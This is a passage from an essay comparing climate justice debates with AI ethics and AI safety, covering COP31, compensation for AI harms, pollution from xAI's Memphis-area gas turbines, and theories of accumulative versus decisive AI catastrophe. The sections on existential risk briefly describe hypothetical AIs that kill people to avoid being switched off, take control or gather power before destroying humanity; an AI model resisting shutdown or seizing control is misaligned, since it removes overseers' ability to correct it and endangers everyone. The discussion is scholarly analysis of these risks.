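The next UN climate conference, COP31, took place that November in Antalya, Turkey. It was the longest in the talks' history and ended on 22 November without the "Antalya pact", the general political agreement its hosts had drafted. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact, which contained no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU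 brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on language about moving away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and say that many of those countries would have accepted the pact even though it offered them little money.

The long-running dispute between preventing warming and paying for its effects continued, but it did not divide neatly into rich countries against poor ones. Fiji and Panama took part in late talks on the text alongside the EU and the UK, while other vulnerable countries wanted to avoid any clause that lacked general support.

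The pact's failure also left countries without a decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. The hosts had already removed that figure from a late draft, according to Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge*, so poor countries might not have got it anyway.

Subjects with their own place on the agenda did better. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that the Turkish presidency counted 36 items on which countries agreed. Countries approved more work on indicators of progress in adaptation, rules for a two-year programme on finance, and new arrangements for the Adaptation Fund, an older fund for projects in developing countries. If adaptation had depended entirely on the pact, it would have got nothing. But a place on the agenda doesn't guarantee agreement, since the programme on cutting emissions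 had one too, and countries failed to agree on it and put it off until 2027.

Countries did adopt a decision on the loss and damage fund, but Hong describes how negotiations weakened it. The poorest countries wanted the decision to call on developed countries for "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions". A weaker draft merely recognised the importance of adequate and predictable resources, and the final text left out even that. Developing countries also wanted the fund to prepare a way to pay quickly after a disaster. Other countries objected to singling this out, so the decision just encourages the board to learn from its experience, including its response to Nepal.

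Donors also offered little outside the negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations* reports $50.2 million in new pledges to the Adaptation Fund, more than half of it from Spain. The United States, the UK, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing.

### Adapting to AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Several of them have worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The group also includes Hilary Greaves, who together with MacAskill argued that near-term effects are often little more than tie-breakers. Her involvement shows that an interest in adaptation is compatible with strong longtermism.

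Most plans for managing AI risk try to control which systems companies build and who gets to use them, which is the counterpart of mitigation in climate policy. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this control becomes harder as more developers learn to build a given kind of system, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They also want society to work on adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once a given number of people have it.

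"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. For example, if fraudsters clone a relative's voice to ask for money, heavy sentences might deter some of them, a bank that delays large transfers would stop others, and refunds would help the people they still cheated. The paper applies this framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, so it covers harms that worry both camps.

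Adaptation on this account is a cycle in which society identifies and assesses the risks, works out possible responses, puts the best ones into practice and measures how well they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society *resilient* if it does this well. They point out that climate planners use similar cycles, but expect adaptation to be especially hard for AI because the technology changes so fast, its effects could be so large, and the path from an AI system to a harm can be indirect.

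Gore's objection applies here too. A company that doesn't want limits on its models can readily support resilience, because other people will do the adapting. Schools have to redesign their exams and hospitals have to patch their computers, whether or not they wanted the technology. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, announced that it would put $25 billion into health research and "AI resilience". The money could do much good, but it also lets a body with a stake in OpenAI's success decide which dangers other people should prepare for. Rich countries at least accepted a duty in the climate talks to help pay for adaptation, while AI companies have no comparable duty.

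Adaptation has limits in both fields. Tuvalu can't adapt to being under water, and nobody could adapt to an AI that had already taken control. People who think an AI takeover is likely will still want to prevent companies from building a system that could do it, just as small islands still want emission cuts.

### Paying people whom AI harms

An AI equivalent of loss and damage would help people whom neither prevention nor adaptation had protected. Some of them can already sue. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone.

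In 2025 Anthropic agreed to make a much larger payment to authors, $1.5 billion or about $3,000 a book, because it had downloaded pirated copies to build a library for training its models. The settlement is nearly twice what all countries have pledged to the loss and damage fund. The authors had a right that a court could enforce, and rich countries refused at the Paris talks to give victims of climate change such a right.

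The EU is about to make such claims easier. A revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. People won't have to prove that the maker of a defective product was careless if it injures them or damages their property. Discrimination or lost income alone won't be grounds for a claim, so the directive wouldn't help someone whom a biased program had turned down for a job. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

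The closest thing to a public compensation scheme comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and the model gave higher scores to parents without Dutch nationality. Officials accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors and demanded back sums that ruined many of them. In December 2020 the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, without making them prove losses of that size. The model caused only part of this harm, since the rules allowed officials to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Unlike a lawsuit, though, the scheme doesn't require parents to show whether the software, an official or the law did the damage.

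Such a scheme is possible when one government is responsible for all the harm. Many AI harms have no single culprit. A translator may lose most of her income to a dozen competing models, and a woman whose photograph an anonymous user has turned into pornography may never find out who did it or with which program. Climate victims have the same problem, because no one can trace a flood to a particular country's emissions. A fund that all the large AI companies paid into would avoid this problem. The United States has compensated people for vaccine injuries this way since 1988, through a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents.

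Deciding which losses count would be difficult. A doctor can recognise a severe reaction to a vaccine, but translators' fees might have fallen even without AI, just as the Philippine coast would have flooded even if the sea had not risen.

A pool might also help with catastrophes. Take again the $100 billion company with a 1 in 100 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, of which it could pay only a hundredth. If ten companies of that size had to share the cost, as countries do under the nuclear treaty that Vanuatu borrowed from, victims could recover up to $1 trillion, or a tenth. The careless company would be no more careful than before, but its nine competitors would now have an expected loss of

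9 × $100 billion × 0.01 = $9 billion

from a system they didn't build, which would give them a strong reason to demand that it be safe.

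## Data centres, where the two complaints meet

A power plant has a known owner and location, unlike an anonymous deepfake. Since 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now a part of SpaceX called SpaceXAI, has burned gas in and around Memphis, Tennessee, to run the computers that train its chatbot, Grok. Much of the exhaust drifts over mostly Black neighbourhoods where the air was already bad. Climate justice writers and AI ethics researchers have equal reason to object, because the harm is environmental, happening now and caused by AI.

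### From one model's carbon to an industry's electricity

AI ethics researchers had raised the subject before most people had heard of chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and their colleagues, cited an estimate by Emma Strubell's team that designing and training one language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The researchers applied the distribution claim to carbon by asking whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or flood victims in Sudan to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

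The 284 tonnes turned out to be far too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) put the true figure 88 times lower, at about 3 tonnes. David Patterson and most of his co-writers worked at Google, which had built the model and so had an interest in a low number, but also had the records. Strubell's team had assumed that Google used less efficient hardware and ran a much larger search for the best design than it did. The correction weakens the example but doesn't answer the question about the Maldives, and the industry has since grown so much that one model's emissions from 2019 hardly matter.

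The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and would use about 945 by 2030, just under 3%. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store email and stream films. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, put data centres' share of US electricity use at about 4.7% in 2024 and between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030.

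Generating electricity for the world's data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, by the agency's estimate, or around 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. Someone who ranks problems by their share of global warming would therefore put data centres well down the list. People living near them may disagree, especially if the developer builds its own power station rather than wait years for a grid connection. In the first half of 2026, American developers nearly doubled the gas-fired capacity they planned for directly powering data centres, to 189 gigawatts.

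### Boxtown and the first Colossus

Boxtown, in southwest Memphis, was a community of freed slaves after the Civil War. It is still predominantly Black, with a median income of $37,000, and has an oil refinery, a steel plant and a power station nearby. In 2024 xAI put a supercomputer named Colossus in an empty factory a few miles away. According to TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, the company wanted about 150 megawatts, but the local utility could promise only 50. xAI brought in 35 gas turbines without air permits. They had a total capacity of 421 megawatts. The mayor said only 15 were in use, but environmentalists took thermal images that showed heat coming from 33.

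City leaders expected the company to pay at least $25 million a year in property tax, and the mayor proposed spending a quarter of it within five miles of the data centres, on things like street and home repairs. Justin Pearson, who represents Boxtown in the state legislature, likened the offer to a bribe and said residents shouldn't have to accept pollution before the city would fill their potholes.

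Measurements from this first site don't show a dramatic change. In The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, University of Memphis researchers modelled the turbines' effect and expected fine particles to rise by about 1%, from a level already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in these particles. But the model relied on emissions the company had reported. At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers looked instead at nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs and can aggravate asthma. The average rose by only 3%, but the highest readings rose by 79% beside the data centre and 9% in Boxtown. The highest readings can depend on a few unusual hours, and the nearby power station had also been running more.

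The city's own tests lasted two days. Residents and researchers later ran monitors from November 2025 to March 2026 and found pollution that regularly exceeded federal health standards, according to News From The States. The county health department replied that regulators hadn't approved this type of monitor, which can be inaccurate in some weather. The researchers said they had corrected for that with the Environmental Protection Agency's own equations, the Memphis Flyer reported. Even with accurate readings, xAI's particles would have been hard to separate from the refinery's. South Memphis had also gone more than a decade without a government monitoring site, so there was no good record of earlier air quality.

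### Sixty-nine temporary turbines

The evidence is much stronger for xAI's second data centre. Colossus 2 is in Whitehaven, another Memphis neighbourhood, but its turbines are about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than twelve months.

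xAI acknowledged 27 turbines in January 2026. By July, according to Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026), Reuters had found emails between the regulator and the company's consultants that put the number at 59. By August there were 69, with a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction, a standard control that uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

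In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Gaffney describes Taylor Logsdon, who was 20 when she bought a $79,000 house nearby. Her children say the noise keeps them awake. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think they could afford to move.

Qiang and colleagues compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide from April to July 2026 with readings from the same days and hours in the previous two years. Near the turbines, the amount in the air had risen by about half. Of 656 urban locations across the country, none had a more abnormal increase in any year since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it spread downwind. Two other power plants nearby couldn't explain it, since they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did.

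About 116,000 people live where the increase was greatest. Of these, 76% are Black, 27% live below the poverty line, and two-thirds live in Tennessee, whose regulators hadn't authorised the plant. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that has been active recently is 25 kilometres away.

Qiang and colleagues also estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year. The fine particles responsible form over several hours as the exhaust travels, so half of the deaths occur more than about 150 kilometres from the plant. Mississippi has 18% of the deaths, Tennessee 35% and other states the rest. The estimate leaves out the most unequal part of the damage, the asthma and other illness from breathing nitrogen dioxide itself, which falls most heavily on the Black neighbourhoods next to the plant.

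The toll may also be too low. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used the same satellite to estimate emissions directly and got about 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026. Qiang and colleagues had worked from a list of the turbines and how often they ran, which gave 216. If the higher figure is right and deaths rise in proportion, the toll would be

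4.4 × (870 ÷ 216) ≈ 18 deaths a year.

Gauld and colleagues' figure includes a correction because their method underestimates emissions at other power plants by a factor of 1.78. Without the correction, the figure would be 489, still more than double. But records of gas deliveries to the site fit the lower estimate. Both teams agree that the turbines pollute, but the number of deaths remains uncertain.

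Gauld and colleagues also calculate that emissions were about 19 times what they would expect from the 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi approved for the site in March 2026. The difference shows how much cleaner the site could be. It doesn't mean the company broke the permit, which covers the turbines that will replace the temporary ones.

### Why nobody fitted the filters

Turbines without catalytic controls produced 78% of the fleet's electricity and 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that, over thirty years, the controls would prevent damage worth about one and a half times their cost if fitted to new turbines. But the controls cost more than the damage they prevent if a regulator counts only the months that a turbine spends at one site, or only the damage inside Mississippi. A "temporary" turbine can pollute other places for decades after it leaves a site.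 The firm that leases these turbines to xAI spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts.

This is the climate problem on a small scale. One government decides how much pollution to allow, and most of the victims live under other governments. Whitehaven's residents have no vote on Mississippi's permits, just as people in Vanuatu have no vote on American coal plants.

The company could have paid. Gaffney cites an estimate that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so a one-gigawatt site would earn at least $10 billion a year. Qiang and colleagues value the deaths from the turbines at $49 million, about half a percent of that revenue. Time was a greater obstacle than money, because a permit can take years and the company loses revenue every month the site is offline.

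### The lawsuit and the appeal to an emergency

The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It wants pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI replied that the turbines were "mobile sources", that it had relied on the state's assurance, and that the law letting private groups bring such suits was unconstitutional.

In June the Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that shutting off the turbines could harm national security because the armed forces use the company's systems, including for operations involving Iran. A Pentagon official said under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary models able to support this kind of work.

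Whyte would recognise the argument from Celilo Falls. This time the government was asking people in Memphis to put up with pollution for a war. Even if the military does need Grok, a turbine with a catalyst supplies the same electricity. The emergency could at most excuse running the turbines without pollution controls for the months it would take to fit them.

The court rejected the department's request on 19 October. By 24 October the department had filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it could end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's suit against xAI. She found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, that this view did not bind the court, and that the turbines were not mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss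 NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

SpaceXAI has agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, and it said it had shut down 11 by the end of August. The permanent turbines will be cleaner, but a study described in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) put their damage to health at $30–44 million a year. The centre, which represents the NAACP, paid for the study. The study's total isn't comparable with the $49 million for the temporary turbines, because it also includes asthma, heart attacks and missed school days.

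In early November, Harress (2026) reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that Musk had announced two more data centres at the site. The whole development should eventually have six and create 100 jobs.

Musk's role is relevant to the interests claim. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and founded xAI the same year. According to TIME, fear of what artificial general intelligence might do in the wrong hands drove him to spend billions on building it. Carnegie Council imagined a billionaire using a distant danger to hide a present one. Musk's fear of a distant danger gave him a reason to create a present one in Memphis, though he may well have built Colossus for the money anyway. It would be unfair to blame the other signatories, because a long enough pause would have spared Southaven the turbines.

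### Whether AI will repay its emissions

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, defended AI's energy use at a Washington conference in October 2024. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

Schmidt has investments in AI, but economists and energy analysts with less to gain also see some merit in the idea. The International Energy Agency estimates that if industries everywhere adopted existing AI applications, they could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, around 5% of the total from energy. It expects data centres to emit about 300 million tonnes that year, or 500 million if AI grows very fast. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, and his colleagues estimate that AI could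 save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes from electricity, food and cars alone, while emitting at most 1.6 billion.

AI predictions have also reduced contrails, which trap heat and cause a large share of aviation's warming. In 2023 American Airlines pilots flew 70 test flights using predictions from Google's AI of where contrails would form. By flying above or below those areas, the pilots cut contrails by 54% but used about 2% more fuel.

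The large estimates describe what could happen if companies and governments chose to use AI this way. The agency warns that nothing currently guarantees they will, and that savings can disappear if cheaper energy leads people to use more of it. Oil companies also use AI to find and pump more oil.

The more important weakness for Memphis is that the agency's 1.4 billion tonnes come from existing applications, such as running power grids and factories more efficiently, and many of these need only small, specialised programs. Predicting contrails, for example, doesn't require a chatbot. To defend Colossus 2 on these grounds, Schmidt would have to show that the most powerful general models will produce additional savings. They may, for instance by helping to invent better batteries, but that depends on research nobody has done yet.

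The target isn't high, at least for carbon. Suppose gas turbines supply a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year, and that each megawatt-hour releases half a tonne of carbon dioxide. The data centre is then responsible for

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.5 tonnes ≈ 4.4 million tonnes a year,

which is about 0.3% of the saving that the agency thinks possible. If the models trained there brought about even one three-hundredth of that saving, they would have repaid their carbon.

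The argument that AI will offset its own pollution works only for pollutants that do the same damage wherever they are emitted. Carbon dioxide is one of these, so saving a tonne in Germany cancels a tonne emitted in Southaven. But nitrogen dioxide harms the people near its source, and cleaner air in Germany will not help a child with asthma in Whitehaven.

Schmidt's bet resembles the longtermists' ranking of AI above climate change, because both weigh a large, uncertain benefit against a smaller, certain harm. His version is less vulnerable to the usual objections because it doesn't depend on trillions of future people or tiny probabilities, and people now alive would see the benefit. But it is worse in that it involves injuring people, which most moral traditions treat as harder to justify than failing to help them. A donor who gives to AI safety instead of flood protection leaves people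 in Sindh without help they might have had, while a company that runs turbines without pollution controls makes people in Memphis ill. Injuring a few to benefit many is usually excused on the grounds that there was no other way, but the company could have fitted the controls.

### Who wants limits on data centres, and why

Civil rights and environmental groups have worked closely together on this. Lawyers from the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice represent the NAACP, which has its own director of environmental and climate justice, Abre' Connor. AI ethics groups have made similar alliances. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations, including trade unions and environmental justice groups, published a *People's AI Action Plan* opposing the Trump administration's plan to speed up data centre construction. That December more than 230 environmental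 groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, citing electricity bills, water and the climate.

Other people want limits on the same buildings because they fear losing control of AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Colossus 2 had roughly 770,000 chips in July 2026.

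The two lines of argument met in Congress. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction of AI data centres until federal law protected the public from dangerous AI, workers from losing out, and communities from higher bills and environmental damage. Sanders had been warning about both jobs and the loss of human control. So a single bill could serve both camps, but the organisations themselves have mostly campaigned separately, and they would disagree about when to lift the ban:

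| Who | What they want | Would clean power be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAACP, in its lawsuit | Permits and pollution controls for the turbines | Yes |
| The 230 environmental groups | A national halt to new data centres | Only partly, because of water use and electricity bills |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | A halt until Congress passes protections | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An international limit on advanced chips | No |

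The two groups would also disagree about where a data centre could go. If SpaceXAI moved Colossus 2 to a desert and ran it on solar panels, the move would satisfy people in Whitehaven but do nothing for someone who fears that Grok's successors might escape human control. That person might even be worse off if the desert were in a country with weaker laws.

Voters seem to be closer to the residents. Harress reports that on 3 November 2026 people across the United States overwhelmingly rejected data centre projects and initiatives. He describes worries about pollution, noise and above all the cost of electricity. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy had just admitted that ordinary customers might have to pay part of a roughly $20 billion bill for powering a Meta data centre, after assurances that Meta would cover it.

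AI safety advocates could gain from this opposition without persuading anyone of the extinction risk, since no one can train a dangerous model in a data centre that a town has blocked. But they can't count on the opposition lasting. Connor's position after the October ruling was that xAI "cannot operate gas turbines without the required permits", and the company already has a construction permit for the 41 permanent turbines.

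## Proposals to join AI ethics and AI safety, and how much joint work exists

Residents who want cleaner air and people who fear losing control of AI can oppose the same data centre for different reasons. Kasirzadeh (2024) offers them a shared reason in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, arguing that the ordinary harms AI ethics researchers study could build up until they destroy civilisation. If she is right, AI ethics and AI safety researchers have been studying different stages of the same disaster.

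### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

Most warnings about AI and extinction concern what Kasirzadeh calls a *decisive* risk, in which one extremely capable system causes an abrupt catastrophe. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill everyone to stop them from switching it off and to turn their bodies into paperclips. Ord makes decisiveness part of his definition, writing that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

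In an *accumulative* risk, many smaller harms weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. None of the AI systems involved has to be superintelligent. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems trivial.

Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have polluted public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on basic facts.
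2. Criminals have taken over internet-connected household devices, such as fridges, and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.
3. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents.
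5. Financial markets, which were already unstable, crash. Riots follow, and governments struggle to restore order because so few people believe what they hear. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as well.
6. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout in step 4 after a terrible month. On this account, people who fight deepfakes or mass surveillance also reduce existential risk, whether or not they believe superintelligence is possible.

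### Cascades in climate research

Climate researchers made a similar argument earlier, and with more data. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines how warming could lead to a global catastrophe through risk cascades, in which one harm sets off others. In a small cascade, a cyclone might destroy power lines and leave people unable to cool their homes in the heatwave that follows.

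A much larger crisis could begin with maize. Four regions grow 87% of the crop, and the annual chance of production losses above 10% rises from about 7% with two degrees of warming to 86% with four. A failed harvest raises food prices, and governments may then ban exports to protect their own people, which worsens shortages elsewhere. Hunger and economic damage can contribute to conflict, conflict can spread disease, and a financial crisis can harm countries whose harvests were fine. Kemp and colleagues expect a collapse to begin in one region and spread, much as the financial crisis of 2007–08 did.

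"Climate Endgame" treats vulnerability as one of the four components of risk, along with the hazard, people's exposure to it and their response. Poverty and weak government are therefore part of the risk. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with 30 million now. Many of these places are in countries that are already unstable.

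This partly answers Crary's complaint that Ord gives too little weight to indirect routes to catastrophe. If a weakened country can set off a global cascade, helping Pakistan recover from its floods also reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues also describe *latent* risks, which do little harm in stable times but become serious after another disaster. For example, a damaged climate might prevent survivors of a nuclear war from rebuilding.

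The climate researchers Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) objected in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that the worst cases deserve study but thought that scientists and the public already gave them too much emphasis, and pointed to the IPCC's use of a scenario with extremely high emissions. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues maintained that catastrophic risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". Both sides may be right about neglect, because climate modellers can overuse a very hot scenario while hardly anyone studies what it would do to societies. In a review that Kemp and colleagues cite, only 189 of 2,143 papers on climate and health discussed the more extreme health effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict.

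Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga made an objection closer to climate justice in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (2022). They said the proposed research gave communities no means of developing solutions suited to their own needs and might leave people feeling hopeless. Kemp and his co-authors wrote in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022) that democratic action and the study of extreme risks "are not in tension". They had called for democratic deliberation in their original paper, though mainly about what to do with the researchers' findings.

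### How likely the accumulative path is

There is much less evidence for the AI version. Kemp and colleagues can cite figures for the early steps of a cascade, such as the effect of heat on harvests, although they know much less about how a food shortage would turn into a global collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario is entirely a thought experiment. She sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one, but that doesn't make either likely.

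A detailed story can also seem more probable than it is. Suppose the 2040 scenario needs five background conditions and a cyberattack, and that each has an even chance of occurring, independently of the others. The chance of all six is

(1/2)⁶ = 1 in 64.

The real figure could be higher, because these conditions probably make one another more likely and other combinations might also cause a collapse. It could also be far lower. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to build computer simulations to find out.

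She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy, for example, shrank in 2020 but was growing again a year later.

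Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her view, in which harms accumulate into a catastrophe that need not be existential. That version is easier to defend, and it would probably satisfy most AI ethics researchers. It would be less persuasive to strong longtermists, who see an enormous difference between a collapse that humanity recovers from and one that it doesn't.

### Harms that destabilise nothing

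Even if the accumulative path is likely, on this argument justice is valuable because it prevents disasters. If identical floods hit Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and Malawi, which doesn't, the flood in Pakistan could endanger the whole world by bringing down a nuclear-armed government. The flood in Malawi would hardly count as an existential concern, even though the people there had lost just as much.

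AI harms also differ in how much they destabilise a political system. The Dutch benefits scandal weakened one by forcing the government to resign in January 2021, but Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest in Detroit had no such effect. The United States was likewise no less stable after it flooded Celilo Falls. A government that ranked harms by how much they contribute to collapse would pay most attention to the groups best able to cause trouble, and least to those who suffer quietly.

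Kasirzadeh could reply that a harm can matter both because it hurts people and because it makes a disaster more likely. Her theory allows this. But then the reason to care about Woodruff is the first one, which AI ethics researchers gave all along, and the link to extinction adds nothing to it.

Many harms have no plausible path to collapse. Kasirzadeh acknowledges in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications. Her list of AI's social risks includes environmental damage and discrimination, which is perhaps the central subject of AI ethics. But environmental damage plays no role in the 2040 scenario, and discrimination is only a small part of a section on rights. Some injustice may even make a society more stable, because a government with effective surveillance can stop protests before they begin.

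The theory also does not resolve the paperclip problem. Kasirzadeh accepts this and proposes two systems of regulation. The first would address decisive risks through central control over the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. The second would address accumulative risks through a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. A government would still have to divide its money between the two. Someone who shares Ord's fears about AI would spend most of it on the first system, while someone who agrees with Whittaker that the danger is a ghost story would spend nothing on that system.

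### Waiting for an accident

The distinction matters for policy because an approach that works against one kind of risk may fail against the other. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. The technology might reach a limit, people might ban further development, the AI's goals might turn out to be compatible with ours, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They think a ban is more likely to result from a serious accident than from calm reflection.

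Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, answers in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that for some accumulative risks a useful accident may never come. She compares this to banking before the financial crisis. Over several decades banks kept less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules. By the time there was a clear warning, the system was already fragile. Central banks now run stress tests to calculate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests for societies that depend on AI. A regulator might, for instance, work out what would happen if a cyberattack disabled the AI systems of every hospital in a region during a blackout.

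She also doubts that the precautionary principle would help. Roughly, this principle tells governments to avoid policies that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. The difficulty is whether to apply it to one decision or to many together. Suppose companies want to release 1,000 AI systems, and each adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. No single release looks reckless, but together they create a risk of about

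1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 100.

A regulator who considers the systems one at a time will approve them all.

In a reply that December, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their account already covers slow disasters because it spans many centuries. They add that a risk can be both slow and sudden, since AI systems might gather power gradually and then destroy humanity all at once. They agree with Vredenburgh about the politics of precaution, but think that precaution would in principle require a ban at some point. They argue that each year of development makes the next more likely, as society comes to depend on AI, and that the total risk must eventually pass whatever level precaution allows.

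This solves the logical puzzle but not the practical one, because nobody knows where that level is. Climate negotiators have an agreed limit, a way to measure how close the world is to it, and a rough idea of how much carbon dioxide it would take to reach it. Kasirzadeh's monitoring bodies would need a comparable threshold for AI, and she leaves setting one to later work.

### How many papers deal with both fields

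If present harms and catastrophic risks are so closely connected, one might expect researchers to study them together. Very few do. To sort their 3,555 papers, about half of them from each field, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had the language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, give each one two scores from 1 to 4. The score for *engagement* measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's arguments, and the score for *integration* measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Counting a 3 or 4 as high gives four modes:

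| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The other 19 papers had no full text online.

An example of coexistence would be a safety paper that includes fairness among its concerns but doesn't discuss what ethics researchers say about it. A bridging paper might examine whose preferences a model should learn when a safety technique trains it on human preferences. In a confrontational paper, an ethics researcher might argue that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems don't have.

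Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, which fits Häggström's impression that most of the hostility comes from the ethics side. Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers. Still, 60% of safety papers never mention AI ethics, and 75% of ethics papers never mention AI safety.

The 95.4% disengagement figure is less alarming than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but a low score could also result from specialisation. A researcher teaching a robot to explore a room safely has no particular reason to discuss racial bias in lending. Judging whether the two fields are unusually isolated would require the same figure for other neighbouring fields, such as two branches of medicine.

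The classification is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was initially only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. When their score differed from the model's, they read the model's explanation and changed their score if it convinced them. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but their scores were no longer independent of the model's.

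They checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare modes, but only 100 of those it had placed in disengagement. If 2% of the disengaged papers belonged elsewhere, that would be about 67 papers, more than the 59 in the bridging category. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", research that brings social science into AI safety and a likely place to find joint work. The count of 59 may therefore well be too low, although bridging would be common only if the error were very large.

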